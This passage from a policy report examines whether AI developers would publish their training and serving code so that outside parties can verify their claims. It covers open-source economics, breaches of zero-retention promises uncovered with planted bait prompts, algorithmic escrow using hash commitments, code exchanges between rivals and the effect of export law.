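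| The developer's claim | What open code contributes | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| This service doesn't save users' documents | Readers can trace where a document goes | Proof that the servers run this code, including any libraries it loads |
| Every answer passes through this filter | Readers can see that no answer bypasses it | The same proof, and tests of how much the filter catches |
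| We didn't use the banned training method | Readers can look for the method in the code | The data, checkpoints, and reruns of part of the training |
| The model can't help anyone build a weapon | Almost nothing | Access to the weights, and long testing that may still miss something |
| We have trained no other large model | Almost nothing | An account of the developer's chips, and a search for hidden ones |

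A company could prove the claims about documents and filters today well enough for its customers, who mostly need protection from carelessness or a rogue employee. A rival state would reasonably want to inspect the chips as well.

Published code can only partly verify the claim about training methods. If the banned method needs its own code, such as a procedure that rewards a model for pursuing goals over several months, readers have a fair chance of finding it, and reruns make it risky for the developer to have used code other than what it published. If the developer can get the same effect by changing the data, the method won't be visible in the published code. An agreement that relies on open code should therefore ban things that can be detected in code, and its negotiators would have to work out what those are before agreeing on the wording.

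## What has led developers to publish, and what could

A developer will choose to publish code if it expects to gain more than it loses. The losses come from competitors and attackers who read the code. The gains might be customers who trust it more, lighter legal duties, or a rival's code in return. Nobody has measured both the gains and the losses for AI training code, but researchers have studied them in an older industry where companies also wrote valuable code and could decide how much to share.

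### How much code companies share by choice

Embedded Linux is the Linux operating system adapted for devices such as routers and factory machines. A company that distributes a modified version must offer the source code to whoever receives it, but needn't contribute that code to the public project. Companies have also found ways to keep parts of their work private without breaking the licence.

For *Patterns of Free Revealing*, the economist Joachim Henkel surveyed this industry and received 268 valid responses. On average, companies revealed 49% of the code they had written, and how much each one revealed depended on how it weighed the benefits against the drawbacks. *Selective revealing in open innovation processes*, which draws on the same survey, found that companies contributed many of their developments without having to, and received informal help from other companies in return.

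*Champions of revealing* (2009) used interviews and a large survey and found no sign that programmers loyal to the open-source community had harmed their companies commercially by giving away too much. It concluded that managers sometimes worry too much about openness. But these companies had already chosen to build on open software, so they were probably readier to share than most. They also kept about half of their code private. An AI developer that shared in the same way would probably hold back its training methods, which a verifier most needs to see.

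*Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) examines why a company would let its rivals have something it invented for its own use. One reason is that a manufacturer can improve the invention and sell it to everyone, including the inventor. Using a game-theoretic model, the paper shows that revealing an invention can be profitable under realistic conditions.

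A simple formula captures the basic trade-off, though it leaves out most of their model. Suppose the invention is worth v to the inventor, and that refinement by others would add r. A rival that gets the refined version gains v + r, and the inventor loses a fraction β of whatever the rival gains. Revealing pays if

r > β(v + r), or r/v > β/(1 − β).

If the inventor loses 20 cents for every dollar its rival gains, the refinement has to add 25% to the invention's value. If it loses 80 cents, the refinement has to add 400%. Leading AI developers compete for many of the same customers, so β is probably high for them. Few outsiders could afford to test improvements to their training code, so r is probably low. Free help is therefore a weak reason for these developers to publish, and a verifier would have to offer them something else.

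### Customers who want proof

*The emergence of openness* (2014) traced how companies that make components for embedded Linux devices began to share code. Their customers asked for it first. Once some companies agreed, others followed, and they began to compete on openness too. Something similar may be starting among companies that run AI models for others.

Many of these companies, known as inference providers, promise zero data retention, meaning they don't normally store a customer's prompts or the replies. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the security company Dragos tested such promises with bait. From July to November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working keys to empty accounts, so if anyone used one, Dragos knew which prompt they had read. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos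 planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October.

Some of the other failures didn't involve a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace where resellers could switch on logging and read customers' prompts. One Chinese laboratory's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, separately admitted that its security system had stored links from requests marked for zero retention and had visited some of them. The company said it had found no sign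 that prompts or replies had reached anyone else.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, responded by removing three of them. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. It withdrew some of these labels only as a precaution, but will require validation before restoring any. Providers that can prove what they do with data now have a clear commercial reason to do so.

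Bait can't prove that, because it only catches people who use what they have read. A provider that stored every prompt but never opened the links would pass the test. Open code, matched to a signed report from the provider's chips, can show that the program has no step that stores prompts.

One of the breached providers, Phala, already offered this kind of proof. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that Phala ran its models only in protected hardware and used open code to support its promise of zero retention. But attackers breached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, getting in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. Phala was apparently among the three providers that OpenRouter removed. OpenRouter had sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of its traffic, and sent nothing after 11 November.

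Volunteers read the code of such services, with mixed results. In August, one group warned that certain controls in the software of another provider, NEAR AI, needed no password. In November, attackers used those controls, together with two flaws the group had missed. Although customers may want proof, Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services share, and of no provider whose bug bounty covers it.

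Cohere, a Canadian AI company, is trying to win customers with this kind of proof. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company launched a protected version of its hosting service on 16 September. It plans to open the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log, export or leak data. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had recently given Cohere an opportunity by reportedly restricting their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy.

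Cohere's *Security Model* describes the build process and the programs inside the protected area as open source, so Cohere may have carried out part of the plan. Some firmware from its hardware suppliers remains closed. Whether a third party can use the evidence also depends on the chip. On Intel hardware, Intel signs a record that others can check later. On AMD hardware, according to Cohere, software on the customer's side signs the record with a temporary key, so only the customer can rely on it. That is enough for a bank protecting its own documents, but not for a regulator checking the record a month later.

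Cohere charged nothing extra for the protected version at launch, so any financial gain has to come from additional sales. Suppose a hosting service has annual sales of $200 million and keeps 40% of any additional sales as profit. If publishing its code brings in 5% more business, the company earns another $4 million a year, and publishing is worthwhile if it expects to lose less than that to competitors. Serving code might meet this condition, but training code probably wouldn't, since a single secret method can be worth far more than $4 million. Customers who worry about their documents also don't need to see the training code.

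TikTok published the code of its Private Verifiable Compute project in December 2025. The project aims to let an AI model work on sensitive data that TikTok can't see. In their talk *Private AI* the following June, Sun and Guzzo (2026) gave three business reasons for the project: it could build users' trust, reduce the risk of holding sensitive data, and allow new products that privacy rules might otherwise block. Proof that it can't see the data might therefore let TikTok launch a product that it otherwise couldn't, which would be a much stronger reason to publish than a few extra sales.

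### When the code isn't the product

Publishing is easiest when the developer's income or influence doesn't depend on keeping the code secret, as with software for testing AI models. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, published Inspect, the program it uses to test models. Anyone can use and change it, including the developers whose models the institute tests, but the institute keeps its most sensitive tests private.

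Harack and colleagues recommend the same division for treaties, perhaps with rewards for people who find flaws in the open software. Each major state would keep some tests secret from everyone else, but public tests would still be useful because more people can run them. The more people examine the software, the more useful its results are to the organisation that runs the tests.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states go further and publish their methods for making AI models safe, including the training code, while keeping their methods for making models more powerful secret. It argues that publishing safety methods wouldn't weaken a state's strategic position, because they reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system but give rivals no advantage. The paper concedes that some methods improve both safety and capability. Training a model on people's ratings of its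 answers, for example, makes it more useful as well as better behaved. For such methods, the paper proposes removing the revealing details where possible and otherwise accepting a small strategic loss. It also concedes that state agencies won't publish voluntarily, so legislatures would have to make them. No state has agreed to do this.

Public funding can also remove the commercial reason for secrecy. Since 2024 a Swiss law has required federal authorities to publish the source code of software they develop, unless security or other people's rights prevent it. Public institutions developed the fully open Apertus model, and a nonprofit developed the fully open OLMo models. None of these developers has to recover the cost of training by selling access.

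Other developers can afford to publish because they make their money elsewhere. Nvidia releases the weights of its Nemotron models with training instructions and much of the training data, and anyone who follows the instructions will probably need chips like Nvidia's. A company can change its mind, as Meta did in 2025 when it became more careful about what it released. A verifier that relies on a company's business model to keep releases open therefore needs a written commitment, or it may lose access when the company starts charging for them.

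These developers have published valuable training code, while customers' demands haven't yet resulted in the leading companies doing the same. But none of these developers trains the most capable models, so an agreement about the most dangerous training would mostly apply to other developers.

### Publishing later: algorithmic escrow

A leading developer might accept publication if it came late enough. Harack and colleagues begin with a registry of algorithms, which might list only a digest of each developer's code and its owner's name. A national regulator with the right to read the code would publish a judgment on whether it followed the rules. Large training runs could then use only approved algorithms. If an international verifier later found a violation, the regulator would lose credibility too, so a state would have more to lose by knowingly approving illegal code.

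Algorithmic escrow adds a duty to publish the registered code once certain conditions are met. Before training, the developer takes its source code S, picks a long random number r, and registers the digest

c = H(r, S).

The random number stops anyone from using the digest to confirm a guess about the code. When the time comes, the developer publishes r and S, and anyone can recompute the digest and compare it with c.

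If the developer replaced the code in the meantime, the digests wouldn't match. To cheat, it would have to prepare two versions with the same digest before registering. With a standard 256-bit digest, finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years for a computer making a billion billion attempts a second.

The digest doesn't show that the developer trained its model with the registered code. The developer would also have to register digests of its data and checkpoints, so that a verifier could later rerun parts of the training. The developer could still refuse to reveal the code or say it was lost, so an agreement would have to treat either as a violation.

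Harack and colleagues suggest several conditions that could trigger publication:

| Trigger | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The code reaches a certain age, such as a few years | Everyone can tell when it has happened | The right age changes if progress speeds up |
| Open models catch up, or all serious competitors probably know the method | The developer has little left to lose | The parties have to agree on how to compare models |
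| The developer plans a very large training run | The verifier can read the code before the model is finished | The largest runs are likely to use the most valuable methods |

The size of the run is the most useful trigger for preventing harm, because a verifier could stop a dangerous run before it ended. Leading developers also have the most reason to reject this trigger, since it gives them little or no delay before publishing.

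Audrey Tang suggested a related escrow in *Safety cases we can check together*. A developer would publish a digest of each model it deploys and record its safety tests in protected hardware. The developer would then reveal the model on a schedule set in advance, for instance once public models are ahead on every tracked risk. Outsiders could then check the old test results against the model that produced them.

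If developers wait to publish until open models catch up, the delay could be fairly short. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with public weights were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which now include the best open ones, had trailed the leading American models by about seven months on average since 2023. These gaps may since have changed, but a delay of three months to a year would be a reasonable starting point for negotiations.

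The earlier formula for a developer's lead shows roughly how much such a delay would protect. If a secret method gives a lead of t months and the developer publishes it after D months, the developer loses only the remaining t − D months, or nothing if D is longer than t. The table assumes that every eight months the rest of the industry halves the computing it needs.

| Delay before publication | Lead lost if the method cuts computing by half | Lead lost if it cuts computing to a third |
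|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 12.7 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | 9.7 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 5.7 months |
| 12 months | None | 0.7 months |

A year's delay would remove almost all of the loss in these examples, and most developers would need less than a few years. But an open model can catch up without using the same method, perhaps because its developer spent more on computing or trained it on a closed model's outputs. The secret code could then still be valuable when the trigger is met, so a developer would probably ask for some extra time after that.

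Delaying publication protects the developer, but it can also hide cheating. If a company used a forbidden training method and published the evidence a year later, the model could have been in use all that time. Harack and colleagues warn that an escrow could contain a lie that nobody discovers until much later, and suggest opening parts of it early, chosen at random or by the verifier.

To allow this, the developer could register a separate digest for each file. Suppose there are 200 files and private inspectors may open 20 immediately. If they choose at random, they have a 10% chance of finding a violation visible in only one file, and about a 66% chance if any one of ten files would reveal it. They would do better to ask for specific files, such as those that define how the program measures the model's error. A developer might accept this more readily than full inspection, because no inspector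 would see the whole method.

The parties could also start with a long delay and shorten it as they came to trust the arrangement. Harack and colleagues describe intermediate steps in which a few assessors read the code first, then experts from important states, and later everyone else. The developer might also have to let the public use a small model trained with the same algorithm before full publication. They admit that even a small model could reveal too much about a sensitive system, such as a military one.

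Governments could reduce what a developer loses by publishing if they funded open research that narrowed the gap between public and secret methods. This would also help verifiers, since a developer with a large secret advantage can train a far stronger model than verifiers would expect from its declared computing power. But better open methods would help everyone else build stronger models too. Harack and colleagues therefore mention sharing the best methods only with a small group of experts and state representatives, who could tell the verifier what performance to expect.

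Some companies have published code after a delay. The games company id Software released the source code of *Doom* in 1997, four years after the game, and later did the same with *Quake*. By then it had newer technology to sell. Bike4Mind, a small AI company, promises in *Bring the Open Back to AI* that each release of its software will automatically become open source after two years. Until then, people can read and use the code but can't offer a competing hosted version of the service. This lets a verifier inspect the code immediately, but it doesn't keep the method in the code secret.

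Algorithmic escrow is still a proposal, and no leading AI developer is known to have registered its training code under an agreement to publish it later.

### Rivals who publish together

A developer might also publish in exchange for a rival's code. Let b be what it loses when the rival reads its code, and a what it gains from reading the rival's. If both publish, each also gains s, because they can check that the other is following their agreement. The developer's total gain or loss is then:

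| | The rival publishes | The rival keeps its code closed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes | a − b + s | −b |
| The developer keeps its code closed | a | 0 |

If the rival won't publish, the developer loses b by publishing first. If the rival has already published, the developer can read that code whether or not it publishes its own, so it will publish only if s is greater than b. Two developers can therefore both keep their code closed even though both would be better off if they both published.

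In a binding exchange, neither developer gets the other's code without revealing its own. A developer will then agree if verification and access to the rival's code are together worth more to it than keeping its own code secret. A leading developer may still refuse. Suppose the leader would lose 10 by revealing its code and gain 2 from reading its rival's, while the rival would lose 2 and gain 10. If each values verification at 5, the leader ends up 3 worse off and the rival 13 better off. The rival could compensate the leader with money or a concession elsewhere in the agreement.

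They would still have to arrange the exchange so that neither could take the other's code without publishing its own. Both could first register digests of their code and then publish it in small portions. With 20 portions of equal value, whoever goes first risks only a twentieth of the total at each step, and either side could use the digests to check that each portion belongs to the registered code. In practice the portions would differ in value, and both sides would want to keep their best methods until last, which would make the final exchange the riskiest.

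Companies sometimes share code with competitors without any such contract. In a model based on embedded Linux, Henkel found that voluntary sharing can be stable. Sharing is easier when companies need different parts of the technology, because each receives code it would otherwise have to write. Leading AI developers have less to offer one another in this way, since they are all trying to train the same kind of AI model.

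Rival states have exchanged sensitive technical information before. As Harack and colleagues note, the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required each side to broadcast data from its missiles during test flights and not to deny the other full access to it. Under its more limited successor, New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on equal numbers of tests, up to five a year each. These treaties are good evidence that rivals will disclose useful military information if both must. But training code would let the other side build the same AI system, whereas flight data show how a missile performs.

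No two leading AI developers are known to have opened their training code to each other under an agreement of this kind. A country that required only its own developers to publish would make them move first. The exchange would probably have to begin with an agreement between governments, which could bind all the developers on their territory at once.

### Legal advantages of publishing

The European Union already gives some developers a legal reason to release their models openly. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must normally keep detailed technical documents for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The provider is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a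 summary of its training data.

The exemption does little to help a verifier check training methods, because a developer can qualify without publishing any training code. It also doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. By the earlier estimate, Apertus is below that threshold. Leading models take far more operations to train, so their developers can't avoid this paperwork by releasing them openly.

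In the United States, the advantage comes from export rules, which generally don't apply to technology and software that a developer has published without restricting who may pass it on, though some encryption software is subject to special conditions. In January 2025 the government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted weights that anyone could download. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

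This treatment of published code could matter for an agreement with China. Under American rules, showing controlled source code to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States. A private inspection by Chinese experts might therefore need a licence, but reading code that was already public would not. A confidentiality agreement like the one Swiss Post used could undo this advantage, because readers wouldn't be free to pass the code on.

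China's draft export controls of October 2026 also favour published technology. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers 23 AI technologies but exempts any that are already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. A Chinese developer might still need permission to publish a listed technology for the first time. If so, a verifier who wanted the code opened would need the state's consent as well as the company's.

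These rules make publishing easier for developers that already want to do it, but they are unlikely to persuade a leading company to reveal a training method worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments could offer a stronger incentive by making publication a condition of something developers value highly, such as public contracts or access to state-funded computing. To help a verifier, that condition would have to require publishing the training code itself.
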